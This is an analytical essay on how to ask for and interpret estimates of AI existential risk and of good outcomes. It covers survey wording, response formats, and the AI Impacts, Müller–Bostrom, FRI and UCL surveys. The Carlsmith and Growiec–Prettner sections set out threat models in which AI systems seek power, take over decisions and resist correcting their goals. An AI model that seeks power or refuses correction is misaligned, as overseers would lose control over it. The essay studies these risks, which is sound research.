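People who agree on every number in the partition can still disagree about whether "no AGI" is a good outcome. Those who count it as good point out that AGI cannot kill anyone if it doesn't exist. Their opponents reply that people would go on dying of diseases that AGI might have cured, and that the other threats to humanity would remain.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the size of the benefits. Let catastrophe be worth 0, a future without AGI 1, a mixed outcome also 1, and good AGI *V*. Building AGI is then better on average than never building it if

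P(good given AGI) × *V* + P(mixed given AGI) > 1.

For Anna, this means good AGI must be more than twice as good as no AGI (*V* > 2). For Ben, *V* only has to be more than 85/75, or about 1.13.

How large *V* is depends on what one cares about. A comfortable person thinking of her own life may gain little from much more money, but she would lose everything by dying. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes work by economists who reason this way. They find that if people are as risk-averse as research suggests, they should accept a chance of extinction from advanced AI only if it is below one in 100,000. Even if people are considerably less risk-averse, a rational society would still give up more than 90% of its consumption to prevent the danger. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might put *V* in the thousands, thinking that good AGI would let humanity settle other planets.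 With *V* that high, even Anna should prefer building AGI to never building it.

One of Hanania's readers rejected the argument from AI's large upside. He wrote that AI clever enough to cure all diseases is much more likely to be capable of killing us too, so the likely outcomes are that we die or that not much changes. This view gives the "good AGI" row almost no probability. But his argument supports only Shapira's "can", the claim that AI is able to kill us, and he would need a further argument to show that it will.

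The "no AGI" row is even harder to judge under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects as doom. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, observe that this definition compares humanity with the best future it could reach, so failing to reach that future is itself a catastrophe. If the best future needs AGI, a world that gives up AGI forever belongs under doom, but a world that only waits fifty years for it does not.

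The comparison with waiting is more useful, because few of AGI's benefits depend on getting it soon. The main drawbacks of waiting are that people die in the meantime and that something else might go wrong. Harford reports that the AI systems in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, compared with under 5% for AI killing around a billion people. If the two forecasts use the same threshold, other causes add at least 3.5 percentage points. Most of those catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild. Toby Ord estimates the chance of a permanent catastrophe over a century at one in six from all causes and one in ten from AI, which leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or about 2% over 25 years.

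Suppose that 25 more years of safety research would cut Anna's risk given AGI from 50% to 30%, and that good AGI would quickly remove the other dangers. If she waits, humanity has a 0.98 × 0.7 ≈ 69% chance of avoiding catastrophe, against 50% if someone builds AGI now. If the same research cut Ben's risk from 10.5% to 9%, waiting would give 0.98 × 0.91 ≈ 89%, about the same as building AGI now. A seventy-year-old with a fatal illness might choose differently from either of them.

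### How good is "good"?

The lowest standard for a good outcome is survival. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI systems seize the Earth and keep people in something like a wildlife refuge, or if people live permanently on spaceships, fleeing AI. A p(hope) that includes these outcomes counts much that nobody hopes for, and it is close to 100% minus p(doom).

A higher standard is that people in general flourish. Aaronson and Barak's "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia" scenarios rest on about the same technical assumptions, but in AI-Dystopia, AI increases surveillance and enriches a tiny elite while many people lose their jobs. They add that people might disagree about which of the two names fits the same future, much as they now disagree about whether modern capitalism has been a success. An asker can narrow this disagreement by naming conditions that can be checked, such as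 health, income and political freedom, and stating how many people must have them.

Wellbeing and human control also don't always go together. Globaia's *How It Could Go* arranges 26 possible futures by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing there is, and in most of them humans give up control. Suppose AI permanently runs everything and people are much happier than before. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) would call this an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares only about wellbeing would call it good, so the same future would count towards one person's p(doom) and another's p(hope).

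Another forum post, *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, raises the possibility that humanity keeps its potential but doesn't use it well. This belongs under "mixed", because it isn't the good future, but people could still do better, so it isn't an existential catastrophe. The forum commenter who imagined a dictator ruling for a thousand years offers a rough test for such cases. If a future is good, people who are certain it is coming should rush towards it, and the commenter would rather slow down than rush towards the dictator.

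The most demanding standard is an extremely good future, which can be defined using Cotton-Barratt and Ord's work on expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They prefer this to Bostrom's definition partly because of regimes that people have a slight chance of escaping. If the people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, but falling under such a regime still seems like the kind of event the term was meant to cover. An existential *eu*catastrophe is an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Escaping from the regime would be one, and the origin of life on Earth was probably another. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope".

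This definition gives an odd result when used for p(hope). Suppose good AGI is worth 100, a mixed outcome or no AGI 10, and catastrophe 0. The expected value of the future is 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 on Anna's probabilities and 76.5 on Ben's. If good AGI arrives, the value rises to 100, which is more than five times what Anna expected and clearly a eucatastrophe on her numbers. On Ben's numbers it is a gain of less than a third, which may not count as "much more". Ben is more hopeful in the ordinary sense, but he could have less existential hope than Anna because he already expects things to go well. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind rather than anyone's credences, but nobody knows the objective probabilities.

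Later writers have used the phrase "existential hope" more loosely. Cliffipedia's *Existential hope*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, mentions a journalist who thinks it involves preparing for opportunities to improve the world, and an anthropologist who studies it as a kind of story people tell about AI.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Interviewers often ask only about the bad end. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 AI safety experts for the probability of an existential catastrophe and had no matching question about a good outcome. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had already shown how to ask about both. They sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as machine intelligence that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical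 human. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and then answer "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The average answers were:

| Group | Extremely good | Good overall | Neutral | Bad overall | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of AI conference | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
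| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 52% and the two bad ones 31%. The abstract mentions only the bad outcomes, as a chance of "about one in three" that superintelligence will turn out badly, although the question was about HLMI.

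The people at the AGI conferences gave the second-highest average for "extremely good" and the highest for "extremely bad", so they seem to have been more confident that AI would have a large effect than about whether the effect would be good or bad. They also supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and giving each group equal weight would lower the average for existential catastrophe from 18% to 14%. These averages are means, so a few very high answers could have raised them.

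The 18% assumes HLMI, so it is not a p(doom). When Müller and Bostrom asked in an earlier question when HLMI would arrive, the median respondent gave it a 90% chance by 2075. Someone who held both views would give 10% to no HLMI by then, 0.9 × 52% ≈ 47% to HLMI with a good outcome, 27% to HLMI with a neutral or bad one, and 16% to HLMI with a catastrophe. However, for the timing question, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Some may have taken that to rule out a ban, in which case their answers reflect only how hard they thought HLMI would be to build.

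Respondents could also tick "never". Twenty-eight people ticked it for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, but even someone who gave HLMI an 85% chance of arriving eventually could answer that way. Only two ticked it for the 10% mark, meaning they gave HLMI less than a 10% chance of ever existing. About 18% of respondents also ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in a question about research approaches, but given their answers about dates, most of them can't have meant it literally.

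People who think HLMI is impossible may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents were more likely to think HLMI impossible.

A smaller flaw is that the scale explained "extremely bad" as existential catastrophe but left "extremely good" unexplained, so one respondent could have been thinking of cheap medicine and another of settling the galaxy. AI Impacts also uses a five-way outcome question in the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

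### A model question

An asker who wants a p(hope) could put it in two parts:

> "How likely do you think it is, in per cent, that someone will build AGI by the end of 2050? If someone does, how likely is each of these three descriptions of the world 30 years after it is built? Your three answers should add up to 100%. *Good*: nearly everyone is healthier, freer and materially better off than most people today, and humans can still change how their societies use AI. *Catastrophe*: AI has killed every human, or humans have permanently lost control of their future. *Mixed*: anything else."

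Under this wording, a future in which people are happy but permanently ruled by AI is a "catastrophe", though an asker who disagrees can move it to another category. If a respondent gives a 60% chance of AGI in the first part and a 55% chance in the second that AGI would turn out "good", her p(hope) for good AGI is 0.6 × 0.55 = 33%. The asker can then ask about the 40% without AGI: whether she expects the science to fail, governments to step in or AGI to come later, and whether she would be glad not to have AGI. If she would, she can add some of that 40% to her p(hope), as long as she reports the 33% separately.

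## Taking the answer: scales, ranges and follow-up questions

Besides choosing a question, survey designers have to decide whether people should answer with a percentage, a ticked box, a range or "1 in N". The choice can greatly affect the results. When the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the format of one question about human extinction, the public's median answer fell by a factor of 750,000.

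### Percentages, bins and "1 in N"

Most interviewers ask for a percentage and accept any number from 0% to 100%. But people tend to give whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, so a respondent who puts the chance at 0.003% has to think of using decimals.

Bins are ranges or descriptions that the asker writes in advance. They are quick to use but can hide large differences. If the lowest bin is "under 5%", someone at 4% and someone at one in a million tick the same box. Bins also suggest which answers are normal. In 2025 FRI asked a panel of experts about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and some household robots could make coffee. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI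 Panel" survey*, complained that no option described less progress than that. One of FRI's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. This is logically correct, but it doesn't remove the worry about anchoring, the effect that the numbers or options people see have on their answers.

A second flaw in the same question was that it asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Their answers don't show how confident they were, because a panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure of it would both answer "30%". FRI at first reported the average answers as probabilities, such as 23% for rapid progress, but corrected its wording that December.

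With "1 in N", respondents fill in the N, so 5% becomes 1 in 20. Very small probabilities are easy to write this way, since each extra zero makes the chance ten times smaller. But if N has to be a whole number, respondents can't give any answer between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 1 (100%), such as 80%. Analysts also have to convert the answers to probabilities before averaging them. The average of 1 in 2 and 1 in 1,000 is about 25%, but averaging the Ns gives 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

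### FRI's test on the public

In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic and that neither group persuaded the other much. FRI also surveyed the general public, and its tournament report includes a test of two formats.

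Asked how likely humans are to go extinct by 2100 from any cause, people who answered in per cent gave a median of 5%. In the other version, people first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, or about 0.0000067%.

FRI changed both the format and the examples, so the test can't show which of them lowered the answers. In the discussion under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter blamed the format, saying that people usually see "one in a million" in talk about lotteries and percentages in talk about elections. Another offered a small bet that the examples mattered more, and suggested an experiment that could help settle it, in which one group would see percentages alongside very rare events and another would see "1 in N" alongside common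 ones, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. A co-author of FRI's expert panel, replying to the forum post about it in 2025, wrote that they were now testing such effects on the panel itself.

### Which answer do people believe?

Neither median looks like a considered opinion. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which alone would suggest about a 1-in-13,000 chance of human extinction by 2100. An answer of 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than that, and 50 times lower than the chance of being killed by lightning given in the example. Someone who has just read about very rare events may decide that extinction must be rarer still and pick a smaller number.

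The percentages are unreliable too. Coleman and Caviola (2023), in *How important is the end of humanity?*, also found a median of 5% among Americans for extinction this century. But Rethink Priorities (2024) reports a median of around 15% for extinction by AI alone by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. AI is only one possible cause of extinction, so its median should be lower, but it was about three times as high. The surveys had different respondents, but a gap this large suggests that many people make up a number on the spot. They may have only a verbal belief, such as "very unlikely but not impossible", which they express as 1% or 5% when asked for a percentage and as one in many millions when given lightning strikes as a comparison.

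It would matter a lot if AI researchers did the same, because their median answer in the AI Impacts surveys is also usually 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, doubts that they do. She points out that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they had all meant something tiny. Finally, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't.

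The point about rounding holds only if the respondent already has a number in mind. A researcher who starts from "very unlikely" could easily answer 5%. The point about people who have thought more is stronger, though interest in the subject may be correlated with concern about it. In a comment under the announcement, an FRI employee expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a tenfold effect would still turn 5% into 0.5%.

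Nobody can check which of the two formats gives more accurate answers about extinction, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". Researchers could still try both formats on rare events whose frequency is known, such as particular accidents, and see which brings people closer to the true frequency. Until someone does this with AI researchers, the safest course is to ask for a percentage and read it back in the other format. A respondent who says 5% can then consider whether she means one in 20, which is only a little less likely than tossing four heads in a row.

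### What researchers name without a prompt

All these formats mention extinction to the respondent. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer. The team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered this question. They sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three per answer. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or roughly 126 people, mentioned existential risk.

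The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately, although the disempowerment category included an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans". Adding both to the 3.4% gives at most 8.4%, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. This is still a small minority, and several of the added answers were probably about present-day systems.

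Few researchers name existential risk as their top concern, even though the median researcher gives it several per cent, because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is almost certain that AI will flood elections with lies can consistently answer "5%" in one survey and "misinformation" in the other. She would name extinction only if it worried her more than anything else. Coleman and Caviola found that people thought the odds of extinction would need to be around 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. If AI researchers have a similar threshold, a group with a median of 5% will mostly name something else.

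Some researchers may also rarely think about extinction until someone asks. AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People can give a number when prompted even if they have never considered the matter, while their answers to an open question show what was already on their minds.

The UCL result is therefore good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry, but weak evidence about how likely they think it is. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in the title of an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The open question can't show that, because people can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict, which they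 say hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. Their own open question does bring out that variety. For example, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to mention existential risk or alignment than those who didn't (5% against 1%).

The two teams also disagree about the UCL response rate, which O'Donovan and colleagues put at 7.6% and AI Impacts at 4%. The first figure matches the 7,595 surveys people started, and the second matches the 4,260 the UCL team analysed. Either way, most people invited didn't answer, so people with strong feelings about AI could be over-represented.

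### Carlsmith's six steps

Another way to get an estimate is to ask for its parts and multiply them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for his own estimate in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, about AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what having power would let them do. He gave a probability to each of six claims about the years up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims were true.

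| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
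| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith's 5% can now see which of his answers they dispute. The two answers of 40% lower the final estimate most. If he had been certain of both claims, the estimate would have been 32%.

In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change like this can look dramatic, but it doesn't take much. Raising the five lower probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the total, and none of them rises by more than 12 points. (These numbers are an illustration and not his own revision.)

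Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the main danger of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, and when many steps are multiplied together, this can make the final number much too low. Six steps at 95% each give 74%, while six at 80% give 26%. People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. By the fifth claim in Carlsmith's list, AI systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage, and a respondent who is still picturing today's world may give too low a number for what happens next. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

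Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in 2022 that the long list of requirements belongs to survival, because humanity needs many things to go right. If survival requires six successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of survival is 26% and p(doom) is 74%. A cautious person who gives every step 80% can therefore reach a p(doom) of 26% or 74%, depending on whether the asker breaks doom or survival into steps.

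Still, the multiplication is correct if the respondent takes the conditions seriously, and it guards against the opposite mistake. A detailed story of how AI takes over can feel more likely than it should because it has so many details. It is sensible to ask for the overall number first and the parts afterwards. If a respondent says 20% overall but her parts multiply to 5%, she can decide whether to change the overall number or the parts.

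### Four factors, two routes to doom

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use fewer steps and add a second route. Their factors are:

- *p*₁: someone builds transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than humans
- *p*₂: given that, AI takes over the most important decisions
- *p*₃: given a takeover, the AI's goals are misaligned with human flourishing
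- *p*₄: given that its goals are aligned at first, the AI is not "corrigible", meaning that it won't correct them when circumstances change or it turns out that they were wrong

Doom can then come from an AI that is misaligned from the start, or from one that begins well and goes wrong later:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Someone who has no idea and answers 50% to every question gets 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Answering 50% to each of Carlsmith's six claims gives 1.6%, because the result depends on the number of steps, as it did with the layers of protection in *AI Survival Stories*.

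The formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, and it assumes that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. It is more useful for showing that similar totals can come from different expectations. Growiec and Prettner invent factor values for several scenarios, and the table below shows three. The last column uses the same factors to calculate the probability of what they call "cornucopia", in which AI takes over and stays on humanity's side.

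| Scenario | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | p(doom) | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |

They match these scenarios, in order, to the published estimates of Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, but warn readers not to attribute the factors to these three people. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for the four numbers.

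### Ranges and other people's opinions

Some people answer with a range. Growiec and Prettner quote Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, at 5–50%. A range like this could mean that the speaker can't decide between the two numbers, that the answer depends on the definition of doom, or that any number in between seems reasonable. The asker has to find out which. Someone evenly torn between 5% and 50% has a credence of 27.5%, and the asker can request that single number. Asking how far the number might move after a year of study gives a more informative range, because it distinguishes someone who says "10%, and I doubt I'd ever leave 8–12%" from someone who says "10%, but it could be 1% or 60%".

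People also hesitate between two numbers because others disagree with them. An independent impression is what someone believes from her own reasoning, and an all-things-considered view is what she believes after taking other informed people's opinions into account. Geoffrey Hinton gave both in 2024, when he said that he personally thought the risk was more than 50%, but that 10–20% was plausible once he allowed for what others thought. If the others averaged 10%, moving from 50% to 15%, the middle of his range, would mean giving his own reasoning a weight of about an eighth. Growiec and Prettner list him at 50%, and a reader who has seen 10–20% elsewhere might wrongly conclude that he had changed his mind.

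Which number is better depends on its use. A minister who can consult only one expert should want the all-things-considered view, since it draws on what other experts know. Someone averaging many experts' answers should want independent impressions. If nine researchers move their numbers towards Hinton's before answering a survey, the average counts part of his opinion ten times, and their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is.

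Without a clear instruction, respondents decide for themselves how far to adjust their answers towards other people's views. In a comment under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one researcher recalled feeling odd about answering 65% in an earlier survey when reputable colleagues would probably say 10%. This researcher gave 65% anyway, but others may not. The distinction between a respondent's own estimate and an all-things-considered view may also explain why researchers' behaviour doesn't seem to match their answers. The post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes machine-learning researchers as far too calm, given that half of them supposedly see at least a 10% chance that their work ends in existential catastrophe. A commenter questioned whether those survey answers were all-things-considered views. A researcher can arrive at 10% by her own reasoning and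 still not trust that reasoning enough to change jobs.

### An interview script

The last thing to ask is what would change the number. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions about the near future whose answers would be most informative about the risk from AI. An interviewer can do this on a smaller scale and check the answers with arithmetic. Suppose a researcher's p(doom) is 20%, and she sees a one-in-four chance that within two years a company will hand all of its AI research over to AI. If that would raise her p(doom) to 50%, she should lower it to 10% if it doesn't happen, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If she says she would stay at 20% if it doesn't happen, her current p(doom) should be 27.5%.

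A short interview might go like this, with the open question first so that the others don't influence it:

> 1. "What worries you most about AI, if anything?"
> 2. "What probability, in per cent, do you give to AI causing human extinction by the end of 2100? You can use decimals."
> 3. "That's about one in [N]. Does it still sound right?"
> 4. "What are you assuming about when AGI arrives and what governments do? What would your number be if you knew that someone would build AGI by 2050?"
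> 5. "Is this your own impression, or have you adjusted it for what other people think? What is the other number?"
> 6. "If you studied the question for a year, how low or how high might you end up?"
> 7. "What is the main reason your number isn't much lower, or much higher?"
> 8. "What could happen in the next two years that would change your number most? How likely is that, and what would your number be if it happened and if it didn't?"

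For answers above 50%, the interviewer can read back the chance of survival instead, so that "80%" becomes "a one-in-five chance that we make it to 2100".

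## A worked case: the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures for what AI researchers as a group believe come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Katja Grace led all four rounds. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare the answers over time.

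### From the invitation to the last page

AI Impacts surveys people who published at leading AI venues in a particular year, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2022 the team invited a random half of the authors. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, which more than tripled the number of invitations. The team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Emails to 1,607 of these addresses bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 people who could have answered.

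The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it named the organisers' affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could have learned more. The team first tested the invitation on two pilot groups, each with 5% of the addresses. It offered one group $50 or an equal donation, and the other group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group. Most recipients then got four reminders in just over a week.

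Of those invited, 2,778 people (15%) answered. The response rate was about 17% in 2022, when 738 people answered, and somewhat above 15% in 2016. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

People who opened the survey could view three pages before they had to answer anything. About 15% of those who viewed these pages left without answering, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

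No respondent saw every question. To cover more topics in about 15 minutes, the team gave most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents. This is the main reason for the low counts under individual questions, which some readers took to mean that people had skipped them. For example, 655 people answered a question about extinction within the next 100 years, and another 1,982 answered one of two very similar questions. Together they make up 95% of all respondents. Asking a random subset makes the results noisier but no less representative.

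### The wording

Two kinds of question in the surveys mention extinction. The first is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question reads, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist ..." Respondents assign probabilities, "adding to 100%", to five kinds of impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

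The second kind asks about extinction directly and doesn't assume HLMI. It has three versions, and each respondent gets one of them. All three start with "What probability do you put on" and contain the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the date:

- The general version gives the cause as "future AI advances".
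- The control version gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The hundred-year version is the general one with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

The first two versions date from 2022, and the third was new in 2023. The only published figure of this kind from 2016 is for the five-way question, where the median for "extremely bad" was 5%. For the next two rounds, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

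| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way: "extremely bad", given HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

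### Why the mean is three times the median

In 2023, the median answer to the general version was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half therefore contributed at least 13.7 points, which requires an average answer of at least 27%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or higher.

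A newspaper that reports "AI researchers see a 5% chance" is giving the median answer, which leaves out that quarter of respondents. The 16% figure is the mean, which weights every answer equally, including those from the few respondents who are nearly certain of disaster. Both figures accurately summarize the same answers, and a reader needs both to see how much researchers disagree.

The abstract of the 2023 paper gives a third summary, that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The range comes from four different questions and isn't a margin of error. The share was 37.8% for the five-way question and ran from 41.2% to 51.4% for the three direct versions. The top figure must belong to the control version, because only that version had a median of 10%, which means that at least half of the people answered 10% or more. (At one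 point the paper has "greater than 10%" instead of "at least", which can't be right because the median would then be above 10%.) Anyone who says that half of AI researchers give extinction a 10% chance is therefore quoting the version with the highest answers.

### Where the answers don't fit together

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the control version should get lower answers than the general one. It got higher answers in both years. In 2023 the means were 19.4% for the control version and 16.2% for the general one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Nobody saw both versions, so the contradiction appears only in the group's answers. Mentioning a particular cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. Yet when the team listed eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, respondents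 rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median below 50%.

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. If the difference is real, the average respondent places only about a ninth of the risk beyond the next century. The forum post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* likewise calls it far-fetched, though logically possible, that much of the risk is more than 100 years away. Some respondents may also have taken little notice of the date.

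A larger gap separates the five-way question from the direct ones. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, little more than half of the 16.2% on the general version, even though nearly everyone answered both kinds of question. This is surprising because the five-way question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should raise the probability given by anyone who thinks the danger comes mainly from HLMI. The most likely reason is that respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must leave room for the good ones, while the direct question mentions only a disaster. Respondents with no opinion might also give each outcome 20%, but that would have raised the average for "extremely bad".

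Answers to the two kinds of question also changed differently between 2022 and 2023. On the five-way question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On the direct questions, the means changed by at most about one percentage point. A journalist writing in early 2024 could have cited the five-way question to report that researchers were becoming much less worried, or the direct questions to report that nothing had changed.

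### The good side

In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents were net optimists, meaning they gave good outcomes of HLMI more probability than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48.4% also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They make up about 33% of the whole sample (0.683 × 0.484). Across the whole sample, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so more than half of those who did were net optimists.

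Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 58.6% still gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely good outcome. Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. That figure would include someone who gave 1% to each extreme and 98% to the outcomes in between, so it doesn't show how many gave both a high probability. However, the paper also reports that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes gave high probabilities to good outcomes too.

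Müller and Bostrom found the same pattern ten years earlier. Their overall mean for existential catastrophe was twice as high, but the most-cited authors in their survey averaged 8%, close to the 9% from AI Impacts' much larger group of published researchers. The two surveys defined HLMI differently, so the match may be partly coincidence.

Other answers from the 2023 survey show that one can infer little about a researcher's general attitude to AI from her probability of extinction. About 55% of the 671 people who got the question said that concerns about future risks from AI are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster and 35% chose slower. 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. A researcher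 could think that the public fears the wrong things, want faster progress because she expects AI to cure diseases, and still want more people to work on preventing a disaster that she considers 5% likely.

### Did the estimate double in 2024?

AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, the month of the panic that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. The new numbers therefore reflected what researchers had thought 21 months earlier.

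According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It got 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general version, the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. For the three direct versions together (1,489 answers), the mean was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median and a rounded mean.

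A comparison with 2023 makes sense only if the wording stayed the same, and it probably did. Portfolio paraphrases the question as the chance that future AI development causes human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. This matches the general version of the 2023 question, which specified no cause beyond AI itself and no date. Grace also says the team has used almost identical questions every year.

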